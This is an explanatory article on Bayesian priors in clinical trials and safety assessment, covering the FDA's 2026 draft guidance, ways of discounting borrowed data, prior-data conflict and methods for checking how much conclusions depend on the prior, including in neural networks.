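In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, for companies that want to base a trial's main conclusion on a Bayesian analysis. One of its examples is REBYOTA, a treatment made from donated gut bacteria that prevents repeated infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a common cause of diarrhoea after antibiotics. The main analysis of the final trial formally included data from an earlier trial, and the FDA approved REBYOTA in 2022 based partly on that analysis. This is a relatively easy case for borrowing earlier data, because both trials randomly assigned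 patients with the same disease to the same product or a placebo.

The FDA recommends that companies fix the prior in the trial protocol, along with the rules for choosing its sources. They should write those rules before they search for studies, and describe what they did to avoid picking only favourable ones. Settling the method while still blinded to the results they plan to borrow can help. They should also list the sources they excluded and why, and consider evidence that the drug might not work.

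Companies also have to justify the relevance of the old data. The FDA lists as possible concerns differences in patients, outcome measures and other treatments, and changes in medical care since the earlier study. In applications to extend the diabetes drugs empagliflozin and linagliptin to children, its reviewers accepted supporting analyses that borrowed data from adults. The reviewers judged the underlying disease similar enough in children and adults, although type 2 diabetes progresses differently in children.

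Companies should report how much the prior influences the result. The FDA suggests giving the prior's mean and effective sample size, and showing how the results change under priors that borrow more or less from the earlier evidence.

### Adult data in a trial of children

The FDA warns that a company could determine the outcome of a children's trial in advance by giving adult results full weight in the prior. The adult evidence alone would already meet the usual success criteria, and it would often outweigh the children's data, whatever they were.

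Suppose a trial of 400 adults found a benefit of 4 points with a standard error of 1. A new trial will enrol 100 children, so its standard error will be 2 if children's outcomes vary as much as adults'. The new trial succeeds if the posterior probability of any benefit exceeds 97.5%. Using the adult results at full weight gives a normal prior with mean 4 and standard deviation 1, which puts the probability of benefit at 99.997% before any child enrols.

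One remedy is a power prior, which raises the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.1, each adult counts a tenth as much as each child, which multiplies the variance of this prior by ten and reduces its effective sample size from 400 to 40. This is the reverse of the cooling used in Bayesian neural networks, and it applies only to the old data.

| | No adult data | Adult data at power 0.1 | Adult data at full strength |
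|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate in children that counts as success | 3.9 | 3.0 | −7.2 |
| Chance of success if the drug does nothing for children | 2.5% | 6.4% | over 99.9% |
| Chance of success if the benefit in children is 4 | 52% | 68% | over 99.9% |

With the earlier evidence at full strength, the trial would succeed even if the children on the drug did 7 points worse than those on placebo. With the power prior, the outcome depends on the children's results, and the company has a better chance of showing a real benefit than it would without borrowing. But if the drug does nothing for children, the chance of a false success is about two and a half times as high.

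### Two routes to a success criterion

The success criteria in the draft usually have the form

P(d > a | data) > c

where d is the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the required probability. The example used a = 0 and c = 0.975. The FDA describes two main ways to choose these numbers, and also allows criteria that weigh benefits against harms.

The first is to calibrate c to the false-positive rate, so that a drug with no effect succeeds in at most 2.5% of trials. In the children's trial with the power prior, this means raising c from 0.975 to 0.990. The estimate in children then has to reach 3.9, the same threshold as without the adult data, so in this simple design calibration cancels the effect of borrowing on the decision. The FDA suggests calibration mainly for trials with noninformative priors and for complex designs that use Bayesian methods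 to decide on changes during the trial.

The second approach is to read the posterior directly. If the prior accurately summarises what was known beforehand, a 98% posterior probability of benefit leaves a 2% probability of no benefit, and the regulator decides whether 2% is small enough. Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek (2026), in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, call this a major break from the past, because the FDA no longer insists on controlling the false-positive rate when the prior is informative. They see the logic, because the false-positive rate is calculated by assuming the drug has no effect, and the earlier evidence may already have made that assumption unlikely.

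Companies that take the second route can report what share of successful trials would be for drugs that work. They simulate true effects from a "design prior", which can differ from the prior used in the analysis. Suppose half of such drugs do nothing for children and the other half have a benefit of 4. With the power prior, 9% of successful trials would be for drugs that do nothing, compared with 5% without borrowing. If 90% of the drugs work, the share for drugs that do nothing is 1% with borrowing. The regulator therefore needs evidence on how often drugs that work in adults fail in children, which a trial of one drug can't provide.

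### Criticism and current status

The choice of route can decide whether a trial succeeds. If the children's trial finds a benefit of 3.5, it succeeds on a direct reading but fails under calibration. Mukherjee (2026), in *Bayesian Approaches in Drug Development*, complains that the draft does not make clear when each route is preferable. BIO, a biotechnology industry group, also asked the FDA to clarify this, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs*. Frank Harrell, a biostatistician who advised the FDA on the guidance, objects to holding Bayesian decisions to long-run error rates at all. As Ji reports, Harrell thinks this creates confusion, because decision-makers need the probability that this drug works.

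Other critics think the draft is too permissive. Scott Evans, Thomas Fleming, Holly Janes and Lori Dodd warned in JAMA that Bayesian methods can give up the benefits of randomisation, let a sponsor's own prior reduce objectivity, and rely on strong, unverifiable assumptions. Gelman (2026), in *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials*, replies that a Bayesian analysis makes full use of randomisation in the new trial, and that priors are based on evidence too. This is a good answer when the borrowed data also come from a randomised comparison, but a weaker one when a company borrows only a control group from past patients, who were not assigned at random and may differ from the new ones. The FDA says that borrowing from randomised comparisons usually requires fewer and more plausible assumptions.

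The epidemiologist Sander Greenland worries about how companies will describe their priors. In Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026), he says that some published priors labelled "weakly informative" push the result heavily towards one outcome, and that the FDA has a record of making exceptions to its guidelines. An FDA spokesperson told Undark that the agency's review is the main safeguard.

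Mukherjee adds that effective sample size measures how strong a prior is but not how much it can bias an estimate. In the children's trial, the power prior counts as much as data from only 40 patients. Yet if the drug does nothing for children, the prior still raises the average estimate from 0 to 1.1 points. Mukherjee wants companies to report this bias for cases where the old and new data disagree.

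Industry groups mostly asked for wider use and less paperwork. PhRMA, which represents drug companies, argued that noninformative priors need less justification because they contain less information, and that strict requirements could discourage their use. That is reasonable for large trials, but the FDA points out that such priors can strongly affect estimates when the data provide little information about a quantity. The American Academy of Pediatrics wanted the guidance to distinguish children by age and size, since adult data may be more relevant to teenagers than to younger or smaller children.

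The FDA took comments on its draft guidance until 13 March 2026 before starting work on a final version. Mukherjee still described the guidance as a draft in an appraisal published on 13 November. It is not binding on the agency or on companies. The RWE Collaborative (2026) at Duke University notes that China's drug regulator released its own guidance on borrowing soon after the FDA's draft, and that the European Medicines Agency is planning a paper on Bayesian methods.

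### When the data contradict the prior

The FDA also asks companies to plan for prior-data conflict. Michael Evans and Hadas Moshonov wrote in 2006 that this conflict occurs when a prior puts most of its probability on values under which the observed data would be surprising. It occurred with the protection system that failed 20 times in 1,000 demands when its assessor had expected one failure in 10,000.

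The usual check for conflict goes back to the statistician George Box, who proposed in 1980 to compare the data with the prior predictive distribution, the forecast obtained by averaging the likelihood over the prior. The prior predictive p-value is the probability, under that forecast, of a result at least as improbable as the one observed. Evans and Moshonov apply the check to a summary of the data that contains everything relevant to the unknown quantity, which helps distinguish a bad prior from a bad likelihood.

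Suppose the prior for an effect is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a study then gives an estimate of 5 with a standard error of 1. The prior predictive distribution for the estimate has mean 0 and variance 1 + 1 = 2. The estimate is therefore 5/√2 ≈ 3.5 standard deviations from the mean, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.0004.

Bayes' rule nevertheless combines the two sources as usual. Each has variance 1, so they get equal weight:

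posterior mean = (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5

posterior variance = 1/(1/1 + 1/1) = 0.5

The posterior standard deviation is 0.71, smaller than either source's. In a comment on the FDA's draft, published with the Undark article, Greenland asked for a table comparing percentiles of the prior, the data and the posterior. Here is part of such a table for this example.

| | 2.5th percentile | Median | 97.5th percentile |
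|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | −1.96 | 0 | 1.96 |
| Data alone | 3.04 | 5 | 6.96 |
| Posterior | 1.11 | 2.5 | 3.89 |

The posterior is concentrated near 2.5, outside the 95% intervals of both sources, because a normal distribution makes large errors extremely improbable. Under the model, it is about 500 times more plausible that both sources are off by 2.5 standard deviations than that one is right and the other is off by 5. A person would more likely suspect that the earlier evidence does not apply, or that something went wrong in the new study.

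The conflict is dangerous because the posterior does not show it. The posterior variance does not depend on the study's estimate, so the standard deviation would be 0.71 whether the study had found 0, 5 or 50. Suppose the effect is the added risk of a side effect, and a regulator would withdraw the drug if the true value exceeded 4. With a flat prior, the data give an 84% probability that it does, but with the prior built from earlier evidence, the probability is 1.7%. A regulator who saw only the second result would leave the drug on the market and feel more certain than before the study.

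### Fixed and adaptive discounting

A mixture prior allows for the possibility that the earlier evidence does not apply. Let half of the prior probability follow the original distribution and the other half a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Bayes' rule updates each part separately, then reweights them by how well each predicted the data. The narrow part gave an estimate of 5 a density of

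exp(−25/4)/√(4π) = 0.00054

and the wide part gave it a density of

exp(−25/202)/√(202π) = 0.035

The posterior weight of the narrow part is therefore 0.00054/(0.00054 + 0.035), or about 1.5%. The posterior mean becomes 4.9 and the standard deviation 1.04, close to the values from the data alone. The probability that the effect exceeds 4 is now 82%.

Mixture priors discount earlier evidence adaptively, so the amount borrowed depends on how well the old and new data agree. With a power prior, the analyst fixes the discount in advance. The next table shows the posterior mean under each prior, with the standard deviation in brackets, for several estimates that each have a standard error of 1.

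| Estimate | Original prior | Power prior, power 0.25 | 50:50 mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 (0.71) | 0.8 (0.89) | 0.6 (0.78) |
| 3 | 1.5 (0.71) | 2.4 (0.89) | 2.3 (1.14) |
| 5 | 2.5 (0.71) | 4.0 (0.89) | 4.9 (1.04) |

The power prior loses some of the earlier information when the sources agree, and still pulls an estimate of 5 down by one point. The mixture keeps more of the earlier evidence when the estimate is 1 and drops nearly all of it when the estimate is 5. At 3, where it is unclear whether the earlier evidence applies, the mixture gives a larger uncertainty than the new data alone. But the mixture favours the new data when the conflict is severe, which is wrong if the new study is flawed, for example by a badly calibrated instrument.

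The analyst has to choose only the power for a power prior, but both the weight of the narrow part and the shape of the wide part for a mixture. If the narrow part started with 95% of the prior weight, it would have 23% after an estimate of 5.

Making the wide part of the prior wider increases borrowing, even when the conflict is just as severe. An analyst might try to be more cautious by giving the wide part a standard deviation of 1,000 instead of 10. That spreads its probability so thinly that it gives very little probability density to an estimate of 5. The narrow part then keeps 58% of the weight, and the posterior mean falls to 3.6.

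Hierarchical models adapt the amount of borrowing by treating the effects in different studies as draws from a common distribution and estimating how much they vary. The model pools all the data if the estimated variation is zero and borrows almost nothing if it is very large. With only two or three studies, however, the data provide little information about the variation, so the analyst's prior on it determines much of the borrowing. The FDA also mentions elastic priors, where the analyst picks a measure of agreement between the earlier and new data and a function that converts it into a degree of borrowing. It warns that this flexibility can make a particular choice hard to justify.

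Researchers often don't explain how they chose to discount earlier evidence. Weru and colleagues reviewed 37 mid-stage (Phase II) trials that used discounted borrowing. Twelve used a fixed discount, and researchers explained the choice in only four of them. Six used a mixture prior, with weights on the earlier evidence ranging from 0.1 to 0.95, and researchers gave no reason for the weight in three of them. They specified the wide part of the prior exactly in only three of the six, so readers of the others could not work out how quickly the earlier evidence would lose influence if new data conflicted with it. Researchers reported a prior predictive check for one of the 23 trials that borrowed from outside sources.

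### Conflict that scarce data cannot reveal

These repairs work only if the new data can contradict the prior. Suppose an assessor uses Beta(1, 9999) for a protection system whose true failure probability is 0.001 per demand, ten times the prior mean. The prior gives a 9% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 demands and a 0.8% chance of at least two, so a check that flags a conflict when the p-value is below 0.05 needs at least two failures. In 74% of such tests, the system would fail fewer than twice and the check would flag no conflict.

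A mixture prior has the same weakness. Suppose the assessor gives half the prior weight to Beta(1, 9999) and half to the uniform prior. After 20 failures in 1,000 demands, almost all the weight moves to the uniform part, and the expected failure probability rises to about 0.02, the observed rate. After no failures in 1,000 demands, 99.9% of the weight moves to Beta(1, 9999), because a run without failures is very unlikely under the uniform prior. The chance of no failures in another 1,000 demands is then 92%, the same as with Beta(1, 9999) alone.

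A more useful alternative would describe a system that is worse than expected but could still plausibly pass the test. If the second part is Beta(1, 999), which has a mean of one failure in 1,000 demands, it still has 35% of the weight after a test without failures. The chance of surviving the next 1,000 demands is then 83%. Whether that is low enough depends on how likely the system was to be ten times less reliable than expected, which the assessor has to judge from the records of other systems.

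## How prior sensitivity is checked

A check for prior-data conflict often finds nothing when failures are rare, so assessors also change the prior and see whether the conclusion changes. This takes a few lines of arithmetic for a simple model but can take weeks of retraining for a large neural network.

### Sensitivity and error

Prior sensitivity is how much a conclusion changes when the prior changes. It is specific to a quantity and a decision, not to the model as a whole. For example, the decision whether to approve the protection system for ten more demands was the same under all three earlier priors, but the decision for another 1,000 depended on which prior was used.

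A conclusion that barely changes with the prior can still be wrong. Suppose a system fails on 20 of 1,000 test demands, but the test conditions were easier than real service, where it fails on 5% of demands. The uniform and Jeffreys priors both give a failure probability of about 2%, less than half the true value.

A conclusion that is sensitive to the prior can still be right. The confident prior Beta(1, 9999) largely determined the forecast of a 0.92 chance of surviving another 1,000 demands. If the system's true failure rate is one in 10,000 demands, its chance of surviving 1,000 is 0.90, so the forecast is nearly correct. The assessor can learn from a sensitivity check how much support has to come from outside the data, but not whether that support exists.

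### Simulating data from the prior

The easiest check, which Gelman and colleagues recommend, is to simulate data from the prior and see whether they look believable. This requires no observed data. *Simulation-based inference for rapid Bayesian parameter estimation in epidemiological models* (2026) ran 1,000 draws from its prior through an epidemic model to see whether they produced plausible epidemics. *PriorWeaver* (2025), which presents a tool for choosing priors, gives negative incomes as an example of what such a simulation can expose.

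Simulation is especially useful when the model uses an unfamiliar scale. In many models of yes-or-no outcomes, the priors are on the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)). A normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 looks vague on that scale, but when its draws are converted to probabilities, 65% are below 0.01 or above 0.99, and only 17% lie between 0.1 and 0.9. With a standard deviation of 1.5, 86% lie between 0.1 and 0.9.

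*Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* (2026) describes an automatic test for this problem. It divides the outcome scale into equal intervals and passes the prior if each interval gets at least a minimum share of the probability. This test would reject the prior with standard deviation 10, but it is the wrong test for an emergency shutdown system. A uniform prior on the failure probability would pass, although it predicts far more failures than any engineer would expect, while a sensible prior would fail because it puts nearly all the probability close to zero.

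A very wide prior can pass a prior predictive check too easily. *Beyond Shared Thresholds* (2026) simulated survey answers from 100 prior draws and found that the resulting intervals covered all the observed frequencies. This shows that the prior did not rule out the data, but intervals wide enough to cover almost any survey result would also have passed. To find out how much the prior affects the answer, the analyst has to change the prior and recalculate.

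### Refitting under named alternatives

The most direct method is to repeat the analysis with other priors that a reasonable person might hold. Often one of these is a sceptical prior, which gives little probability to large benefits. An enthusiastic prior gives them more. The FDA suggests that a sceptical prior could be appropriate if several closely related drugs have failed, though it notes that sceptical priors have not been standard practice in drug development.

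The software package *bayprior* (Penn, 2026), which is used to document priors, includes an invented cancer trial in which 18 of 40 patients respond to a drug. The trial is meant to show a response rate above 30%. One expert's prior has a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and another's has a mean of 42% and a standard deviation of 10 points. The planned analysis weights the two priors equally. Suppose that success requires a 95% posterior probability that the rate exceeds 30%, and that a sceptical prior has a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 8 points.

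| Prior | Prior mean | Posterior mean | Probability that the rate exceeds 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 20% | 36% | 83% |
| Cautious expert | 30% | 38% | 93% |
| Planned mixture | 36% | 42% | 97% |
| Optimistic expert | 42% | 44% | 99% |
| Enthusiastic | 45% | 45% | over 99% |
| Uniform | 50% | 45% | 98% |

The trial succeeds under the planned prior but would fail if the cautious expert had been the only one consulted. An analyst who checked only against the uniform, "noninformative" prior would have missed this and called the result robust, because that prior is more favourable to the drug than the planned one.

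The choice of sceptical prior also needs to be justified. Penn describes sceptical priors as centred on the value that the trial has to beat, which is 30% here, but the example centres its sceptical prior on 20%, which represents someone who expects the drug to do clearly worse than the target. If the sceptical prior were centred on 30% with the same width, it would be identical to the cautious expert's prior.

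Refitting tests only the alternative priors that someone chose, so a company that picks three similar priors will get similar results. One way to limit this problem is to set the alternatives by rule. *A Practical Framework for Sensitivity Analysis in Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) refits its model with the prior variance multiplied by 100, and again with the prior standard deviation halved and the mean shifted slightly. The FDA wants companies to plan their alternatives in the protocol, before they see the results.

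### Local derivatives

Instead of choosing alternatives, an analyst can calculate how fast the answer changes as the prior starts to move. For the protection system with a Beta(a, b) prior and x failures in n demands, the posterior mean is (a + x)/(a + b + n). Its derivative with respect to a is

(b + n − x) / (a + b + n)²

Raising a from 1, its value in the uniform prior, to 1.1 adds about 0.0001 to the posterior mean, whether the 1,000 demands produced no failures or 20. This increase is 10% of the mean after no failures but only 0.5% after 20, so analysts have to compare a derivative with the mean itself, or with the margin by which the system meets its requirement.

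Derivatives are reliable only for small changes. After no failures, the derivative of the mean failure probability with respect to b is about −0.000001, which looks negligible. Extrapolating linearly to b = 9,999 would give a mean of about −0.009, which is impossible. The correct value is 0.00009, a tenth of the original mean.

### How far the prior must move to reverse the decision

Regulators usually want to know what someone would have to believe for the decision to change. *Tipping-point analysis* shows this by changing one feature of the prior in steps until the conclusion reverses.

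Take the operator who requires a 90% chance that the system survives its next 1,000 demands. With a Beta(1, b) prior and 1,000 demands without a failure, the chance is

(b + 1,000) / (b + 2,000)

This chance reaches 0.9 at b = 8,000, so the operator can approve the system only if the prior includes about 8,000 imaginary successes. A reviewer can compare that number with the actual records. The manufacturer might have records of 10,000 earlier demands with one failure, of which the reviewer accepts only 5,000 as relevant, including the failure. The chance is then 0.86, and the system does not qualify.

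*Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (2021) describes an early use of this reasoning by the statistician I. J. Good, in a dispute over extrasensory perception. Believers and sceptics would never agree on a prior, but working backwards from a chosen posterior shows what prior belief each side would have to justify after seeing an experiment.

*Efficient Prior Sensitivity and Tipping-point Analysis for Medical Research* (Ohigashi and Sugasawa, 2025) applies the method to a simulated lymphoma trial with 280 treated patients and 140 controls. The analysis also borrows data from 100 patients outside the trial. The amount of borrowing depends on s, the prior standard deviation of the difference in log death rate between the outside patients and the trial's controls. A smaller s means more borrowing. Ohigashi and Sugasawa lowered s from 1 in steps of 0.01, and the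 95% interval first excluded "no benefit" at s = 0.25. To conclude that the drug works, one has to believe that the two groups' death rates typically differ by less than about 28%, which is something a cancer specialist can have an opinion on.

Refitting the model for all 91 values of s took 202 minutes. Ohigashi and Sugasawa got almost the same tipping point, 0.26, in one minute by fitting the model once, at s = 1, and *reweighting* the result. Since the likelihood does not change, each posterior draw θ only needs the weight

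new prior density at θ / old prior density at θ

Weighted averages over the draws then approximate the posterior under the new prior. The approximation fails if a few draws carry most of the weight. The usual warning sign is a small effective number of draws, 1/Σw², where the weights w are scaled to add up to one. This number measures the quality of the calculation and is unrelated to a prior's effective sample size. It fell from 80,000 to 20,000 at the smallest s, which is still ample. *Adaptive clinical trial design with delayed treatment effects using elicited prior distributions* (2025), which uses reweighting to vary the strength of a prior at an interim analysis, recommends reporting the effective number of draws with every reweighted result.

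A tipping point also depends on which quantity the decision uses. A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are if there is no effect with how probable they are if there is one. Take an estimate z standard errors from zero, based on n observations with variance 1, and a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation τ on any real effect. With k = nτ², the Bayes factor in favour of no effect is

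√(1 + k) × exp(−(z²/2) × k/(1 + k))

*The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* (2025) shows that whenever the estimate is more than one standard error from zero, there is a single prior width, τ, at which the Bayes factor switches from favouring an effect to favouring no effect. For z = 2 and n = 50, this happens at τ = 0.99. The Bayes factor favours an effect by 1.7 to 1 at τ = 0.5 and no effect by about 1.5 to 1 at τ = 1.5. Yet if there is an effect, the probability that it is positive is 97% under the narrower prior and 98% under the wider one. A decision based on the direction of the effect is therefore insensitive to a change of prior that reverses the Bayes factor.

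### Power-scaling

Named alternatives and tipping points require someone to choose what to vary. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, propose a check that software can run automatically on almost any fitted model. It raises either the prior or the likelihood to a power α close to 1. A power above 1 strengthens that component and a power below 1 weakens it. The steps are:

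1. Fit the model once and keep the posterior draws, along with the prior density and the likelihood at each draw.
2. To scale the prior, give each draw θ the weight p(θ)^(α−1). To scale the likelihood, use p(D | θ)^(α−1) instead.
3. Smooth the largest weights, and issue a warning if the weighted results are still unreliable.
4. Measure the distance between the weighted and unweighted distributions of each quantity, on a scale from 0 to 1.
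5. Do this for α slightly above and slightly below 1 (1.01 and 1/1.01 by default), and divide the average distance by the change in log₂ α.

The result is the sensitivity per doubling of α. Kallioinen and colleagues suggest treating 0.05 or more as a warning. For a normal posterior, a value of 0.05 corresponds roughly to the mean moving by 0.3 standard deviations when α doubles. They chose the threshold from experience with examples and expect users to adjust it.

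The derivative of the posterior mean is ln 2 times the covariance, over the posterior draws, between θ and the logarithm of its prior density. For the earlier conflict between a prior centred on 0 and a study that found 5, this gives −0.87 per doubling of α. That is 1.2 posterior standard deviations, so this posterior is highly sensitive to its prior.

Comparing sensitivity to the prior with sensitivity to the likelihood suggests a cause. The next table shows the protection system's mean failure probability when either the prior or the likelihood is squared (α = 2), which has a larger effect than the smaller powers used in practice.

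| Prior and test of 1,000 demands | Original mean | Prior squared | Likelihood squared | Suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), 20 failures | 0.0205 | 0.0200 | 0.0202, with a 30% smaller spread | Data dominate |
| Beta(1, 9999), 20 failures | 0.0019 | 0.0010 | 0.0034 | Prior-data conflict |
| Beta(1, 9999), no failures | 0.00009 | 0.00005 | 0.00008 | Weak data |

When the data dominate, strengthening the likelihood narrows the posterior, while changing the prior barely affects it. When the prior and the data conflict, both changes matter, and they move the estimate in opposite directions. When the data are weak, only changing the prior has much effect.

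Kallioinen and colleagues tried the check on a model that predicts body fat from 13 simpler measurements, such as age, weight and wrist circumference. They gave every coefficient the same normal prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Simulations from this prior looked reasonable, and so did the posterior. But under power-scaling, the wrist coefficient had a prior sensitivity of 0.12 and a likelihood sensitivity of 0.09, which suggests a conflict between the prior and the data. No other coefficient had a prior sensitivity above 0.03.

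The wrist coefficient was sensitive to the prior because wrists vary much less than abdomens (the variances were 0.83 and 102.65). An extra centimetre of wrist can correspond to a large difference in body fat, so the same prior was loose for the abdomen but tight for the wrist. After the researchers widened each prior according to how much its measurement varied, the wrist coefficient moved from −1.45 to −1.86 and its prior sensitivity fell to 0.00.

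They caution against adjusting priors until the warnings stop. Here the original prior was a default that nobody had chosen with wrists in mind. If it had come from real knowledge, the conflict would have been a finding, and changing the prior might have been wrong.

Analysts can also run the check separately for each person or machine. *Hierarchical Temporal Point Process Modeling of Aggressive Behavior Onset in Psychiatric Inpatient* (2025) modelled outbursts among young psychiatric patients with autism. When it estimated each patient separately, the estimates for those with few or no outbursts were highly sensitive to the prior. Estimates for vehicles or sites that have not yet had an accident are likely to be highly sensitive too.

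*priorsense* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2025), the accompanying software, works with models written in Stan and JAGS, two widely used programs for Bayesian analysis. It needs only one fitted model, so there is little excuse for skipping the check, although low sensitivity values prove less than they appear to.

### What power-scaling misses

A uniform prior has constant density, and raising a constant to any power gives another constant. Every draw therefore gets the same weight, so the prior sensitivity is exactly zero, whatever the data.

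Power-scaling the uniform prior is badly misleading for the protection system after 1,000 demands without a failure. Suppose a regulator requires 95% confidence that the failure probability p is below 0.001. Under the uniform prior, the confidence is 63%, so the regulator refuses approval. Under the prior uniform in log p from 10⁻⁹, the 95% upper bound is 0.0004, so the regulator approves. The choice of prior reverses the decision, but power-scaling the uniform prior shows no sensitivity.

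The result even depends on how the programmer writes the model. If the unknown in the code is log p instead of p, the same uniform prior on p has a density proportional to p on the new scale. Raising that density to the power α and converting back gives Beta(α, 1). The 95% upper bound, 0.0030 at α = 1, becomes 0.0019 at α = 0.5 and 0.0047 at α = 2. Two programmers with the same prior, data and posterior would therefore reach opposite conclusions about prior sensitivity.

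A uniform prior with an upper limit is more dangerous. The earlier assessor whose uniform prior stopped at 0.001 would again get a prior sensitivity of zero after 20 failures in 1,000 demands. The likelihood sensitivity would be high, because strengthening the likelihood moves the posterior closer to the limit. According to the table, this pattern means that the data dominate, but the prior is holding the estimate at a twentieth of the observed failure rate. The check misses this because raising a prior to a power cannot give probability to values that the prior excludes.

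Small changes in α can also miss the effects of a large change in the prior. In a study of treatments for children's ear infections, Kallioinen and colleagues deliberately used an unreasonable prior for how much the children varied. Power-scaling flagged that parameter but found no sensitivity in the treatment effects, even though refitting with more reasonable priors changed them.

Reweighting posterior draws doesn't work when the new prior is very different from the original. Only about four of 4,000 draws under the uniform prior would have p below one in a million, and those four would have to represent the 52% of the probability that the logarithmic prior puts there. For a failure probability, the assessor should refit the model with a prior spread over powers of ten, regardless of the result of the automatic check.

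### Checking a neural network

These methods are harder to use with a neural network. Reweighting becomes unreliable because a network has so many weights. Suppose the posterior for a million weights is still close to their standard normal prior. With α = 1.01, the logarithm of a draw's importance weight has a standard deviation of about 7, so a draw one standard deviation above the median counts about 1,200 times as much as the median draw. A few draws would therefore dominate the reweighted estimates. With 1,000 weights, the factor is only about 1.25.

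The weights' sensitivity to the prior would mean little anyway. Kallioinen and colleagues saw this in a much smaller model, a Gaussian process fitted to measurements of head acceleration in a simulated motorcycle crash. After they widened one prior, all four parameters still had prior sensitivities above 0.05, but the predictions no longer depended noticeably on the prior. They advise analysts to check the sensitivity of the quantities of interest, especially in complex models whose parameters have no clear meaning.

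Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty*, show that uncertainty about weights and uncertainty about predictions can move in opposite directions. They trained networks to predict properties of molecules, such as boiling point, with a probability distribution on only the last layer of weights. If zᵢ is the signal that reaches the last layer's weight i, and σᵢ is that weight's posterior standard deviation, the variance of the prediction due to these weights is approximately

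Σ zᵢ² σᵢ²

The researchers then narrowed the prior on these weights. The posterior for the weights also narrowed, as expected, but the predictions became more uncertain and less accurate. For the property they studied most closely, both problems worsened sharply once the prior standard deviation fell below about 0.01. The pattern was similar for five other properties.

Under the formula, a narrower prior can increase the uncertainty of a prediction because the earlier layers are trained at the same time and can change the signals. For example, signals of 2 and 0.1 with weight uncertainties of 0.05 and 1 give a prediction with a standard deviation of 0.14. If a narrower prior reduces the weight uncertainties to 0.03 and 0.3 but both signals become 1, the standard deviation rises to 0.30. Choi and colleagues found that networks with narrow priors sent more of their signal through the uncertain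 weights. They present this as a contributing cause because their experiments also changed other features of the network.

An auditor who looked only at the weights would have concluded that the narrower prior made the model more confident. Refitting only the last layer, a common shortcut that takes little compute, would probably have led to the same wrong conclusion. In ordinary Bayesian linear regression with fixed inputs and noise, a narrower prior can only reduce the variance of a prediction, but retraining the whole network had the opposite effect.

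Choi and colleagues tested on molecules from the same sources as the training data and say that their benchmarks do not capture shifts to new kinds of molecules. Their study supports checking predictions instead of weights, but it does not show how sensitive predictions are to the prior on unfamiliar inputs. Those inputs need a separate check, because priors that lead to similar predictions on familiar inputs can lead to very different ones elsewhere, as with the sensor that always read zero.

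A practical check is to retrain the network with a few prior widths and compare its predictions on a fixed set of inputs, including conditions missing from the training data, such as night scenes and failed sensors. Each version needs several runs from different random starts, because a difference in predictions between two priors means little if runs with the same prior differ as much. Choi and colleagues used 30 runs for each setting. That many runs is feasible for a small molecular model but not for a very large model, whose developer may have to test smaller versions and argue that the results carry over.

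The comparison should use whatever signal triggers the safety response. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) compares two such signals, the total uncertainty of a prediction and its epistemic part. In networks trained on 5,000 handwritten digits, both signals scored a picture of clothing higher than a digit in about 94% of pairs. In networks trained on 5,000 small photographs, with a prior built from an already trained network, total uncertainty picked out scenes from another dataset in 93% of pairs, while the epistemic part did so in only 61%. The images and network design changed along with the prior, so the prior may not have caused this gap. Even so, a developer who checked only one signal could miss a weakness in an alarm based on the other.

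### Sensitivity to the likelihood

All these checks could show that the prior hardly matters without examining the likelihood. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026), which traces how a Bayes factor changes with the prior using one extra model fit, states that dependence on the likelihood is outside its scope.

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compare the two. They ask how much the expected cost of a decision could rise if someone altered the posterior slightly in the worst possible way, or did the same to the likelihood. For a common family of alterations, and apart from a shared constant, the answers are

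posterior sensitivity = standard deviation, over the posterior for θ, of the expected cost given θ

likelihood sensitivity = average, over the posterior for θ, of the standard deviation of the cost given θ

Let the cost be the number of failures in the protection system's next 1,000 demands, under a uniform prior.

| Test record | Posterior sensitivity | Likelihood sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 failures in 1,000 demands | 4.5 | 4.5 |
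| 2,000 failures in 100,000 demands | 0.44 | 4.4 |

A hundred times more data reduces the sensitivity to the posterior by a factor of ten but barely changes the sensitivity to the likelihood. Gotoh and colleagues prove that the posterior sensitivity disappears once the data determine θ completely, while the likelihood sensitivity generally remains. For example, someone who knows the failure probability exactly can still be wrong about whether failures come in clusters.

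These figures do not test the prior itself, because the alterations start from the posterior. If the prior has excluded the true value and the posterior is concentrated on a wrong one, the posterior sensitivity is close to zero. A high likelihood sensitivity shows how much an error in the likelihood could affect the estimate, not whether there is one. To look for such errors, the assessor has to refit the model with a different likelihood, for instance one in which failures can be correlated or each operating condition has its own failure rate.

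### What to report to a safety reviewer

A sensitivity report can look thorough but give the reviewer little information. Penn's package calculates five measures of conflict between a prior and the data, but Penn notes that all five depend on the same standardised distance and are "not five independent pieces of evidence." The package also produces a complete document with a checklist based on the FDA's draft guidance. This helps a reviewer find information, but software can't judge whether the right alternative priors were tested.

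Besides a justified prior and results under alternatives, the FDA's draft asks companies to describe what the prior implies for any transformed quantity of interest. It also asks them to compare the model's predictions with the observed data and to supply their code, software versions, random seeds and evidence that the sampling worked. For safety decisions in general, a report should also include:

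- the exact decision, the quantity it depends on and the required threshold
- data simulated from the prior, in units that an engineer or doctor can judge
- alternatives fixed before the data came in, including a sceptical prior and, for a failure probability, one spread over powers of ten
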